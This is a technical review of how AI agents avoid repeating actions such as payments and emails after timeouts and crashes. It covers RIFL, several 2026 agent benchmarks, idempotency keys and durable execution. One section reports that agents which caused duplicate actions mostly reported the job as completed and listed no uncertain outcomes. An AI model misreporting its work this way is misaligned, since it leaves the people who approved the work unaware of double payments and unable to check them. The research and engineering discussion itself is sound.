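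*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, a protocol that works inside RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps data in the memory of many servers. Each client labels its requests with its own unique number and a counter. The server saves a completion record, containing the label and the result, in the same atomic step as the requested change. If the request arrives again, the server returns the saved result.

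The completion record also moves with the data, so if a server crashes and another takes over its data, the new server has the record when a repeated request arrives. Adyen's keys don't have this property across regions. The extra work adds about 530 nanoseconds to a write that takes 13.5 microseconds.

RIFL clients tell the server which replies they have received, and the server then deletes the records of those requests. Lee and colleagues rejected fixed expiry times because a fixed expiry time would let a client that was disconnected for too long repeat a finished request unnoticed. To handle crashes, each client also holds a lease, which lapses unless the client renews it. The server checks the lease with every request, so a client can't repeat a request after the server has deleted its record. The client may still not know whether the original request succeeded, but the system can detect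 and report that uncertainty. Kudu's designers decided that leases were not worth the complexity.

Lee and colleagues also show that an idempotent operation isn't always safe to repeat. In their example, one client writes the value 2, and the server crashes before replying. A second client then writes 3, and the first client's retry changes the value back to 2. Similarly, if an agent marks an invoice as "paid" but never receives the reply, and a bookkeeper then changes the status to "disputed", the agent's retry would erase the bookkeeper's correction. A completion record prevents this because the server returns the old result without writing anything.

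RIFL's guarantee requires that the servers store its records reliably and that the client doesn't crash and lose its state. A web server might use RIFL for its own requests and still crash before it answers a customer's browser, which may then send the whole order again. Each layer could add its own identifiers, but the last client in the chain is a person, who doesn't attach an identifier to each click. Lee and colleagues conclude that users must be able to recognise an effect, for example by finding an order in their history, and decide for themselves whether to repeat the request. For the invoice, the payment record should therefore show the person the invoice number.

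### Emails and services without keys

RIFL can save a completion record together with a change because it controls the storage for both. An email takes effect outside that storage, so the harness has to send it and record it as sent in two separate steps. If the harness crashes after sending the email but before recording it, it can send the email again after a restart. Recording the email first avoids the duplicate, but a crash can then mean that the email never goes out. The same problem arises with a payment company or a supplier's website that doesn't accept idempotency keys.

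A service can also pass work on to another company. The payment service might accept the agent's key but then instruct a bank that doesn't accept keys, so its guarantee covers only the first step. Similarly, a mail server's acknowledgement confirms only that the server has the message, not that the recipient does.

Without a key, the client can wait if it knows the longest time that a request can stay in progress, which Li calls Δ. It waits for Δ + λ after the timeout, then checks for the effect. If the service in the example promised that no request would run more than 15 minutes after a timeout, the agent would check just after 10:17. A payment that was still missing would never run, so resending it would satisfy the second part of Liu and colleagues' rule. If the new request also timed out, the agent would have to wait another 17 minutes. According to Li, few services document such a bound.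 A client that guesses one can still pay twice if a request takes longer. Waiting also doesn't prevent a network from delivering one request twice.

The agent can also ask a person, which settles the question if that person can find out more than the agent. They may learn by phoning the bank that the payment is in a queue. If they only open the same list of payments at 10:09, they see nothing either, and if they then tell the agent to resend, the supplier still gets 1,000 dollars. The person can, however, choose which mistake to risk. If they tell the agent to resend even though it might pay twice, they have allowed a possible second payment, which the original approval did not.

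If neither waiting nor asking settles whether the payment went through, the agent should stop and report the outcome as unknown. A useful report gives the amount, the invoice number, the time of the request and the time of the last check. The harness should also save the status as "unknown", because a later job might resend a payment marked "failed".

The best choice also depends on how much harm a repeat would do. If an email has the invoice number in its subject line, the recipient can easily recognise a second copy, so resending it may be better than risking that it never arrives. An unpaid invoice is usually easier to put right than a double payment, so an agent that can't rule out that the first payment went through should normally not pay again until somebody has checked.

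## How often do AI agents repeat an action after an error?

How often an agent repeats an action after an error depends mainly on the kind of error and on whether the service accepts idempotency keys. Several preprints from 2026 measure this by giving agents simulated tasks and deliberately making some requests fail. Li's LIMBO benchmark, published in September 2026, covers the widest range of failures. The strongest models tested almost never repeated an action after a reply was lost, but they did so in more than half of the runs in which the request took effect late.

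### How LIMBO works

LIMBO simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li gives the agent an ordinary office job, such as charging three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance department. The jobs come from twelve templates, which Li fills with different names, products and amounts. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

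Of the eleven kinds of request that are unsafe to repeat, only two accept an idempotency key: charging a card and posting to one of the social platforms. Agents can look up most past actions, but some lookups lag. For example, a sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. One social platform has no lookup.

In each run, Li's software makes one chosen request go wrong in one of twelve ways:

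- Four end in a timeout. The request never ran, it ran and the reply got lost, it runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or it runs after a delay of between 40 seconds and 2 hours.
- Two end in a status 500 error, one with the request executed and one without.
- In one, a batch stops halfway and the agent sees a timeout.
- In one, the network delivers the request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success message.
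- Four are clear failures in which nothing ran: a temporary outage, a lasting outage, a rate limit and a renamed field.

The agent can also wait on a simulated clock or escalate to a simulated operator. The operator answers after 15 simulated minutes and knows the true outcome of every request that returned an error. Escalation is therefore more reliable in LIMBO than it often is in an office.

A grading program compares a ledger of everything that took effect with what the job required, so no language model has to judge the result. Li counts a run as an exactly-once success if the agent finished the job, damaged no other records and caused no duplicates.

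Li ran 25,930 episodes in total. The main experiment covers nine models from five providers. Li calls six of them frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Two are weaker, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li leaves it out of the combined figures.

### Duplicate rates by type of fault

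| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, and the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, and the service reported a server error | Status 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

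After a lost reply, the frontier models nearly always checked first whether the action had taken effect, found that it had, and moved on. The weaker models more often repeated the request right away, especially after a server error. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a status 500 and immediately sent the email again, although the first copy had gone out.

The same check failed when the request was still in progress. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It looked at the list of recent posts, didn't find the post and published it again. The original appeared 90 seconds after the agent first sent it. GPT-6 Astra met the same fault in the same job and also didn't find the post, but it escalated to the operator instead of resending, so the post appeared once.

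All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lookups that lag, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. For example, if an email leaves 90 seconds after the request and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder, it becomes visible at 210 seconds. If the request timed out at 30 seconds and the agent then waited 120, the agent would check at 150 seconds and find nothing. Among the 84 runs in which the agent never resent the request, only 1% produced a duplicate.

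Models differed more on late commits than on any other fault that a lookup couldn't resolve. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate at 25%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 46%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest of the frontier models at 72%. These figures are imprecise because there are only twelve job templates and runs of the same template tend to have the same outcome. The 95% interval is 13% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra and 55% to 85% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra is still probably better at this.

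Under redelivery, all eight models had rates of 74% or 75%. The agent sees a success message, so it has nothing to react to. The rate therefore mostly reflects how many of the requests in LIMBO lack protection against a repeat. Li confirmed in a later experiment that the same models would have scored far lower on a set of services where every request accepted a key.

For the same reason, none of the rates in the table apply directly to a payment company that honours keys. When a request took effect but the agent saw an error, the frontier models duplicated only 1.5% of requests that accepted a key. They attached a key in 98% of these runs without being told to. An agent is much less likely to pay the 500-dollar invoice twice through such a service than to send an email about it twice.

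When the request had never run, agents finished the job in 99% of runs and caused duplicates in 0.6%, so their low duplicate rates did not come from refusing to retry. They caused no duplicates in the runs without a fault.

### What automatic retries do

When a software library retries calls automatically, the model has no chance to check whether the first call worked. Li tested four models with the retry layer described earlier, which silently repeats calls after timeouts and server errors. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, and half of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate. Using a better model barely helped. GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 51%, and the much weaker MAI-Code 1.1 Flash fell from 59% to 48%.

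This layer caused extra charges and emails, but a developer who didn't count the effects could easily mistake it for an improvement. With it, the agents still completed every job, made fewer tool calls (6.6 per run instead of 8.7) and finished in less than half the simulated time. Li also tested a layer that retried only after rate limits and temporary outages, where the service has done nothing, and the results were practically the same as with no layer. Automatic retries are therefore safe if a developer limits them to errors of that kind.

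*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found similar harm from blind retries. The researchers ran each of twelve business workflows in pairs, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement, to separate agents that failed to recover from agents that couldn't do the job at all. The harness resent any failed call up to three times. With two small open-weight models from Meta's Llama family, this produced duplicates in 53% of 960 trials. Larger commercial models also produced duplicates often, at rates of 66% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2.

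Sah and colleagues then moved the fault to before the service had changed anything. With the same retry rule, the two commercial models recovered in 78% of the trials in which they could do the job normally, compared with 21% after a lost acknowledgement.

### Does it help to check before a retry?

In August 2026, Mansoor and colleagues tested a software wrapper around each of an agent's tools. After an unclear error, the wrapper checks whether the action took effect and retries only if it didn't. They gave Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in all. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76%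 to 20% on the invoice task.

The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, whereas many current models check without being told. The samples are also small. Mansoor and colleagues write that the reduction in duplicates is significant in every setting, but their table gives p = 0.0502 and p = 0.0622 for the customer task at the low and medium levels, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

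A separate test at the medium fault level used a version that checked but never retried. It had duplicates in about 20% of runs and completed about 80% of the tasks. The full wrapper, which could also retry, had duplicates in about 28% of runs and completed about 72% of the tasks, compared with 42% and 58% for the baseline. The difference between the two checking versions could easily be chance, but retrying brought no visible benefit. A retry can repair a real failure, but it is also another request that can time out or take effect twice.

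Checking before resending a request is less reliable at preventing duplicates when the record being checked is out of date. In LIMBO, Li looked at runs in which the reply was lost and the agent checked before resending anything. Of these runs, 0.8% ended in a duplicate when the lookup was up to date, compared with 13.4% when it lagged.

A lookup that misses recent actions can be worse than no lookup. Across faults in which the request took effect but the agent saw an error, the frontier models duplicated 28% of unprotected requests with an up-to-date lookup, 31% with a lagging one and 13% with none. Without a lookup, they escalated to the operator in 87% of runs. With one, they relied on its results, which couldn't show a request that was still in progress. The advantage of having no lookup comes partly from LIMBO's all-knowing operator, so these results don't justify removing lookups in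 a real company.

*Did it happen?*, a concurrent preprint by Shengyao Sun (2026), also compares cases in which agents see the same timeout but the outcomes differ. According to Li's summary, Sun used 81 software engineering templates and five models, which retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. That rate is far above Li's 0.5% for frontier models, but Li's agents could look up most of their actions and were explicitly asked to act exactly once. Sun left out lagging records and half-finished operations, so the benchmark doesn't cover cases where a status query is misleading.

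*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tests agents working for a simulated online shop whose payment company, ledger, order system and bank feed disagree about whether a customer has paid. The agent must decide whether to ship the goods, retry the payment, refund it, wait or do something else, and is scored by how much money the shop loses. The 321 cases include 45 pairs that look the same when the agent starts, but the payment will succeed in one case and fail in the other. Agents have a tool that queries the true payment record. It is a better lookup than an ordinary list of completed payments because it returns "unknown" until the outcome is final.

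Three Google models each completed a subset of 86 episodes. They used this tool in 99.6% of episodes and nearly always waited. They took an irreversible step, such as shipping, before the outcome existed in only 0.4%. The best of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, made exactly the right decision in 93% of episodes, the same rate as a hand-written rule that refuses to act until the payment is final. Its mistakes cost an average of $14 per episode, compared with $6 for the rule. This fits with LIMBO, where models went wrong after a lookup returned an empty list for a payment in progress. A lookup that returns "unknown" seems to make them wait, though nobody has compared the two kinds of lookup in one experiment.

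FinalityBench provides little evidence about models, however. All three models come from one company, two others hit rate limits, and the model scores cover accuracy and money but not duplicates. The paper's limitations section also still includes a statement that the software has never called a model, which contradicts the results and appears to be left over from an earlier version. The findings about hand-written rules rest on a much larger set of 14,445 episodes. In those episodes, rules that retried a payment with its original key never caused a duplicate charge, while rules that used a new key caused one whenever the original payment went through after all.

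### Keys on every request

To find out how much the services themselves matter, Li changed LIMBO so that every request that was unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Li kept the jobs and faults the same and didn't tell the agents to use the keys. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for redelivery.

Agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the remaining duplicates came from how they used it. Li examined the runs in which an agent resent a request that was still in progress. In 432 of them the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those runs produced a duplicate. In the other two the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both produced a duplicate. Models can also pick the wrong key for reasons unrelated to the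 payment. Liu and colleagues found that changing the description of a second, irrelevant key greatly affected how often one model reused the valid key.

Li therefore tested a "guard", a layer of under 200 lines of code that attaches keys automatically wherever a service accepts them. Before an identical retry, the guard checks whether the earlier request took effect, and it blocks the retry if it can't check. It also reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the guard and with keys on every request, exactly-once success reached 99%. Without those keys, even a version of the guard with perfect knowledge of every request, including those in progress, reached only 87%, because software on the agent's side can't stop the network from delivering a request twice.

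Sah and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the client to send keys, because the service must also honour them. In their first test with the small Llama models, the harness attached a key to every call that changed something, but only three of the twelve workflows used a service that honoured it. Duplicates fell only from 53% to 45% of trials. When they later made the service recognise repeats in all twelve workflows and reran the two commercial models, there were no duplicates in 960 trials, compared with duplicates in 58% of trials for the same models with blind retries.

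These 960 trials repeat the same twelve workflows many times, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. The simulated services kept their record of keys in memory for a single run, and Sah and colleagues didn't test whether the protection survives a restart. The agents still failed in 21 of the 762 trials where they could do the job normally, mostly because the model's provider returned an error before the agent had called any tool.

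Keys were much less useful when a fault interrupted an operation with several steps. Sah and colleagues tested four such workflows, including a database change that failed after creating only some of its tables. Duplicates appeared in 82.5% of trials with blind retries and 81.6% with a key on each call. Neither method recovered any of the trials. A key can prevent a second copy of one step, but an agent still has to find out which steps are complete and repair the rest. Their test with full support for keys covered only lost acknowledgements, so it doesn't show how much full support would have helped here. In LIMBO, Li made a repeated batch resume where it had stopped, and duplicates in interrupted batches fell from 25% to zero.

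### Waiting instead of using a key

As described in the previous section, a client without a key can wait out a request that may still be in progress. Li tested this with a layer around the tools that held back each retry until a set time plus the documented lag had passed since the original request, then checked whether that request had taken effect.

| Method | Exactly-once success, fixed delay of 90 seconds | Exactly-once success, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time per run with the longer delays |
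|---|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 60 seconds | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 120 seconds | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every request | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every request and the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds did better than offering keys. Waiting works for every agent if the wait is longer than the delay, whereas keys fail if an agent leaves one out of its first request. Runs took slightly longer with waiting, at 3.8 minutes instead of 2.9. If a service documents a short time limit for processing a request, a developer could reasonably choose to wait.

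When delays ranged up to two hours, none of the waits Li tested before a retry came close to the results with idempotency keys. A one-hour wait covered only 82% of the delays, and in the rest every retry caused a duplicate. Li chose this spread of delays rather than measuring it on real services, so the exact percentages may not hold for them. A 60-second wait was nearly useless in both cases, so adding a short pause "to be safe" may achieve very little.

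Li registered the main hypotheses before the first experiment but later added the tests of waiting and of keys on every request. These added tests deserve somewhat more caution than planned ones, even though the effect of keys is very large and Sah and colleagues independently found a similar one.

### Instructions, warnings and safety layers

Agents duplicated actions less often when their instructions asked them to act exactly once. Li removed that sentence from the instructions and reran part of the main experiment with six models. The duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. Weaker models accounted for most of the first increase, rising from 29% to 51%, while frontier models rose from 4% to 7%. Duplicates may therefore be more common in ordinary use than in the main experiment, because few people who tell an agent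 to pay an invoice add that it should pay only once.

Longer advice added little for the strongest models. Li gave agents five sentences of rules, such as checking before repeating an action and reusing the same key. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 67% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol already followed most of the rules, and their success rates barely changed, with Opus staying at 77% and Sol going from 79% to 78%.

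Tool documentation also affects the rate of duplicates. When Li removed every statement about how quickly new records appear, the rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning to each tool that it was not safe to repeat didn't lower the rate, which went from 22% to 24%. Agents seem to benefit more from knowing how far to trust a lookup than from a general warning.

One safety layer made a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, less careful. The layer notified the model that it would check before any identical retry. In runs with a late commit, the model then escalated to the operator 3% of the time, down from 12% without the layer, and retried after a check 88% of the time, up from 59%. The layer's check couldn't find a request in progress either, so duplicates on late commits rose from 50% to 71%. The same layer raised overall exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, which rarely checked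 carefully by itself. Li suggests that a safety layer should attach keys silently, or state that an outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

The harness made almost no difference to the duplicate rate. Li compared a minimal harness with three that developers use in practice (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI), and the rates ranged from 26% to 30%. When Li offered keys on every request and ran GPT-5.6 Sol in all four, the rate fell to zero in each. But Li gave all the harnesses similar instructions and allowed them only LIMBO's tools, which removed some of their usual differences. The test of the retry layer suggests that a harness that automatically retries tool calls could produce many more duplicates.

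### Do agents notice the duplicates?

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs had at least one duplicate. In 90% of them the agent reported the job as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing in the report form's field for actions with uncertain outcomes. A person who had approved a $500 payment would read that the agent had paid the invoice and would have no reason to look for a second payment.

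Carelessness explains only part of this, because many of the duplicates came from redelivery, where the agent sent one request, received one success message and had no sign of a problem. But after a late commit, the agent knew that a request had timed out and that it had sent another. It could have listed the action as uncertain, and the person could have checked the records an hour later. Someone who relies on an agent's report should therefore compare it with the service's records, at least after a run with a timeout.

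Agents also showed no sign of taking more care when an action was impossible to undo. After an unclear error, they repeated emails and ticket comments without checking first in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference may be due to chance.

### From test rates to live rates

None of these papers reports a duplicate rate from agents in live use. All are preprints that test small sets of tasks on simulated services. Li says the code and run records will become available on publication, so others can't fully check the results until then.

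The percentages also apply only to requests that have already gone wrong. To estimate how many duplicates to expect, a company would need to know how often each fault occurs on its own services. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 requests to services like those in LIMBO, and 20 run but lose their reply while 5 run late. At the frontier models' rates, the 20 lost replies would cause about 0.1 duplicates (20 × 0.5%) and the 5 late requests about 2.8 (5 × 56%). A rare fault can therefore cause most of the duplicates, and a company that tests its agent only with lost replies would miss those duplicates.

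## Where should an agent's idempotency key come from, and what happens after a crash?

An idempotency key protects a retry only if the retry carries the same key as the first attempt. Some part of the agent's software therefore has to choose the key before the first payment request goes out and still have it for any retry, possibly after a crash. The model, the software library and the harness can each do this, but they fail in different situations.

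### Four sources of a key

Most simply, the model can write the key as an argument of its tool call. A software library can instead generate a random key for each call it receives. The harness can also compute the key from the request with a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same short value. Or the harness can create one identifier for each intended action, save it to disk, and send it with every attempt.

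Four cases bring out the differences:

- **Network retry.** Software below the harness resends the request unchanged after a broken connection.
- **Reworded retry.** The model reads a timeout message and calls the payment tool again with a different note.
- **Crash.** The harness stops just after sending the payment and restarts from its saved state.
- **Two wanted payments.** The person has approved two identical deposits of 500 dollars to one supplier and wants both to go through.

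| Source of the key | Network retry | Reworded retry | Crash | Two wanted payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | Same key | Same key only if the model copies it | Same key only if the harness saved the tool call | Two keys, unless the model reuses the first |
| The library makes one per call | Same key | New key, so a second payment | New key, so a second payment | Two keys |
| The harness hashes the request | Same key | New key if the hashed text changed | Same key if the harness rebuilds the same request | One key, so the second deposit never goes out |
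| The harness stores one per action | Same key | Same key if the harness links the call to the earlier action | Same key | Two keys if the harness recorded two actions |

The network retry is the only case that every key source handles safely. A library's key stops working when the retry reaches the library as a new call, so Stripe tells developers to save their own key in that case. Hashing can instead merge two payments when the person wanted both. A stored identifier can pass all four tests, but only if the harness can tell whether a new tool call continues an old action or starts a new one.

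### Computing the key from the request

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* advises developers to create the idempotency key by hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. It warns against using timestamps or random identifiers generated at the time of a retry, because the retry then gets a different key. With hashing, the harness doesn't have to store the key. After a crash, it can compute the key again if it still has the workflow's identifier and the original request.

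Including the workflow's identifier in the key also distinguishes some identical payments. If one workflow pays May's rent and another pays June's, the two payments get different keys and both go through. But if one workflow makes two separate 500-dollar deposits to a supplier, both get the same key. The service then returns the first request's result for the second, and the agent may report that it has paid 1,000 dollars when the supplier has received only 500.

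tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself*, a blog essay, objects that a hash of the request assumes a caller that repeats itself exactly. A model may reword its call after a timeout, and even putting the fields in another order changes the hash. The service then receives a new key and pays again.

The advice and the objection concern different kinds of retry. AWS's method works when the harness saves the request and resends the saved copy, because the body doesn't change. The method may fail if the model writes the call again.

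A harness can reduce this problem by hashing only the fields that define the payment, in a fixed order and format. A developer has to define this rule for each tool, as with any rule for recognising reworded calls, and a rule that is too loose merges separate payments. The method works better for payments, which have a few exact fields, than for emails, which are mainly text that a model may phrase differently each time.

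Mansoor and colleagues add the time to the hash:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A timestamp bucket is the time rounded down to the start of a fixed interval, so all requests within one interval get the same value. The paper doesn't give the interval's length, but suppose it is five minutes. A payment request sent at 10:04:40 belongs to the bucket that starts at 10:00. If the harness computes the key again at 10:05:10, the request falls into the next bucket and gets a different key.

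With five-minute buckets, a retry sent 30 seconds later falls into the next bucket if the first attempt came in the last 30 of the bucket's 300 seconds, which happens 10% of the time. In general, the chance of crossing a boundary is the delay divided by the bucket length, reaching 100% once the delay is as long as the bucket. Two intentional deposits with the same payload, sent one minute apart, fall into the same bucket 80% of the time, and the second is lost.

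Changing the bucket length reduces one error but increases the other. With one-hour buckets, the 30-second retry gets a new key in 0.8% of cases, but the second deposit disappears in 98%.

The 10% applies only when the harness recomputes the key. The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues describe uses one key for all attempts within a tool call, so its own retries are safe. The key may change when the model issues a new call or the harness restarts. It also changes when another agent takes over the task, because the agent's identifier is part of the hash. For such handovers, AWS recommends passing on the original workflow's key or a value derived from it.

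Stripe also suggests deriving the key from an object the user already has, such as a shopping cart. For the invoice, the key could be "pay-invoice-1042". It stays the same if the model changes the note, the harness crashes or a different agent takes over.

A key built from an invoice number causes trouble when one invoice legitimately needs two payments, for example because the supplier accepts instalments, or when the first attempt failed for lack of funds and the service has stored that failure. The harness could add a counter to the key and raise it only after confirming that the earlier attempt ended without a payment. A key built from an invoice number is also easy to guess, which can expose stored responses at services like Adyen.

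### Can a model pick the right key?

If the model writes the key, a retry depends on whether it copies the right string from its context. Liu and colleagues tested this in RetryBench with four software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, creating a release and posting a review comment. They told the model that the original request had timed out and that a lookup showed no effect. In the prompt, they gave it the original key, said that the service would recognise the key for 24 hours, and warned that a different key would give no protection. The model then made a single choice between retrying with a key, retrying without one, waiting, declaring the task complete and leaving the outcome unresolved.

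In some prompts, Liu and colleagues added a line with a second key that was useless for this request. Only the description of that key varied. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, made these choices in 40 runs per description:

| Description of the useless key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the useless key | Waited or left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
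| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The word "recovery" may have made the second key look like the one to retry with. More surprisingly, explicitly labeling that key as unrelated also made the model much less likely to finish the task. In those runs the model didn't risk a duplicate, but it left work undone that it could have completed safely.

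Two other models in the series, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, did not show this problem and chose the valid key in all 40 runs for every description.

Luna's result also held up with new wording. Across three more phrases of each kind, Luna chose the valid key in 27 of 120 runs when the useless key was called a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the useless key had a neutral name. Small changes in wording still mattered, as Luna chose the valid key in 39 of 40 runs when the other key was labelled "not suggested for use", but in only 25 of 40 when the label was "not an endorsement". The keys' names also had an effect. With the original "unrelated" label, Luna chose the valid key in 15 of 20 runs when that key was named "key-B" and in 7 of 20 when it was named "key-A".

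In practice, a second key could easily appear in a tool log or an example the agent retrieved. An agent that pays ten invoices in one session might have ten keys in its context. But Liu and colleagues tested only four artificial tasks with one decision each, and they ran the models with reasoning switched off. They also didn't test long random strings, which real keys usually are.

A second experiment offered no key and changed the order of the possible actions. Terra retried in 38 of 48 runs when "retry" came first in the list, but in 139 of 144 when it came later. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, retrying in 27 of 48 runs and 112 of 144, respectively. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

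The harness can avoid these errors by setting the key itself and ignoring any key the model supplies. Li also recommends this, after finding that retries with a changed key caused duplicates.

### Storing one identifier per action

To store an identifier, the harness saves a record before it sends anything. The record for the invoice could contain a random key, the tool, the arguments, the time of the first attempt and a status such as "unfinished". The order matters because if the harness sent the payment first and saved the key afterwards, a crash in between would lose the only key that could identify the payment.

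It is harder to recognise a reworded call as another attempt at the same action. The tianpan.co essay proposes making the key from the workflow's identifier, the step number and the tool's name. Every attempt at step 4 then gets the same key, however the model words the call. If steps 4 and 5 are separate deposits to the same supplier, they get different keys, so the supplier receives both.

This works well for a plan with fixed steps, but many agents choose each step as they go. If the payment times out at step 4 and the model calls the tool again, a simple counter would count the new call as step 5 and give it a new key. The essay acknowledges a related gap, where a model decides to do the same thing at two points in its plan. As a backstop, it suggests comparing the meaning of each new call with recent ones and asking for confirmation when they are very similar. But two separate 500-dollar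 invoices from one supplier would also look similar, so the harness would sometimes ask for confirmation of legitimate payments.

For payments, a cautious rule is easier to justify. While a payment's outcome is unknown, the harness can hold back any other payment of the same amount to the same payee, unless it belongs to a different approval. The approval is a better identifier than the step number because it exists before the model makes any call and stays the same if the model rewords the call.

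### Resuming from a log

To recover from a crash, the harness needs both the saved key and a way to find out where it stopped. One way is durable execution, in which the runtime logs the result of each completed step and uses the log to continue from there.

Suppose a program must read an invoice, generate a key, pay the supplier and email the finance department, but the machine running it crashes before sending the email. Another machine runs the program from the beginning, takes the results of the first three steps from the log instead of repeating them, and sends the email. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, part of the documentation for its durable execution software, calls this rerun a "replay", although nobody is reusing a message or an approval.

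If the runtime also logs the model's responses as steps, the rerun after a crash uses the same tool call word for word, so the model can't reword the payment request. This doesn't help when the model sees a timeout during normal operation and writes a second call, because that call is a new step.

AWS tells developers to generate the idempotency key inside a logged step. If the program generated a random key outside a step, the rerun would produce a different one, and the service would treat the repeated payment as new. A crash before the runtime saves the key is harmless, because no payment request has used it yet. One of AWS's code examples replaces the random key with the step's identifier, which stays the same in every rerun and so works like the position-based key in the tianpan.co essay.

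Developers can choose between two settings for a step that the runtime might not finish:

- **At-least-once**, the default. The runtime starts to log the beginning of the step and runs the step immediately, without waiting for confirmation that it has saved the entry. After an interruption, it runs the step again. This suits a payment with an idempotency key.
- **At-most-once.** The runtime waits until it has saved the entry, and only then runs the step. After an interruption, it reports an error called StepInterrupted instead of running the step again. AWS recommends this setting for effects such as charging a card or sending a one-off text message.

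The at-most-once setting applies to each attempt, not to the whole workflow. If the developer has also set the step to retry after a failure, the runtime can treat the interruption as a failure and make the payment again. AWS therefore tells developers to switch off retries for such a step.

This combination guarantees that the runtime executes the step at most once. AWS's claim that it will "guarantee the step runs exactly once end-to-end" is too strong, because if the machine crashes after saving the entry but before sending the payment, the runtime never runs the step again and the supplier is not paid.

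### Why the log can't settle a lost reply

Suppose that after a crash the log contains an entry for the start of the payment but none for its result. As after a timeout, the payment may never have run, may still be in progress or may have gone through. More detailed entries wouldn't solve this, because the runtime can record the payment only after it takes effect at the service, and a crash can always happen in between. The runtime has to get the missing information from the service, either by querying it or by repeating the request with the same key and reading the response.

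AWS's guide to idempotent tasks recommends a store of earlier results as well. Before each action, the harness looks up the action's key in the store and returns the saved result if the action has already succeeded. Otherwise it carries out the action and records the result. If the harness crashes after making a payment but before recording it, the store contains no result, so the harness sends the payment again after restarting. AWS also advises passing the key to the external service. Only that second measure prevents a duplicate in this case, so the payment can still be duplicated if the service doesn't accept keys.

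If a retry returns a duplicate-request error, the agent should confirm that the payment exists before it reports the invoice as paid. AWS advises treating this error as success because it usually means that the first attempt succeeded. But a 409 error can also mean that the first request is still running, as at Stripe, or that the parameters have changed, as in OpenAI's checkout tests.

### From reservation to reconciliation

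Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime that combines a log, idempotency keys and a check after each crash. It handles an action in four stages:

1. **Reservation.** The runtime checks that the action is authorized and saves a record with an identifier for it.
2. **Dispatch.** It marks the action as in progress and sends the request. The idempotency key is a hash of the action's identifier and its contents.
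3. **Completion.** It saves evidence of the result and marks the action as finished.
4. **Reconciliation.** After a crash, it looks for actions that are still in progress. If it has no saved evidence of a result, it queries the service, which may report that the action took effect, that it didn't, or that the outcome is unknown. An unknown outcome stays unresolved.

After restarting, the runtime would find the invoice's unfinished record and check with the payment service whether it had made the payment. If it had, the runtime would mark the record as finished without resending the request.

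In November 2026, Song Xu ran this system against a simulated service that could add an alert, update a support ticket or change the status of a case. The inputs were 96 saved model responses to 24 constructed cases. The experiment interrupted the runtime at chosen points, and a separate record at the service showed what had actually happened. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the counts below apply to each platform.

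The full runtime produced no repeated effects in 200 pairs of trials with either a crash after the action took effect or a repeated request. Three simpler versions, which had no durable record of actions for recognising repeats, each produced repeated effects in 117 of the 200 pairs. Two of these versions had blocked all 100 unauthorized actions in another part of the experiment. Authorization checks therefore don't prevent the runtime from carrying out an action twice.

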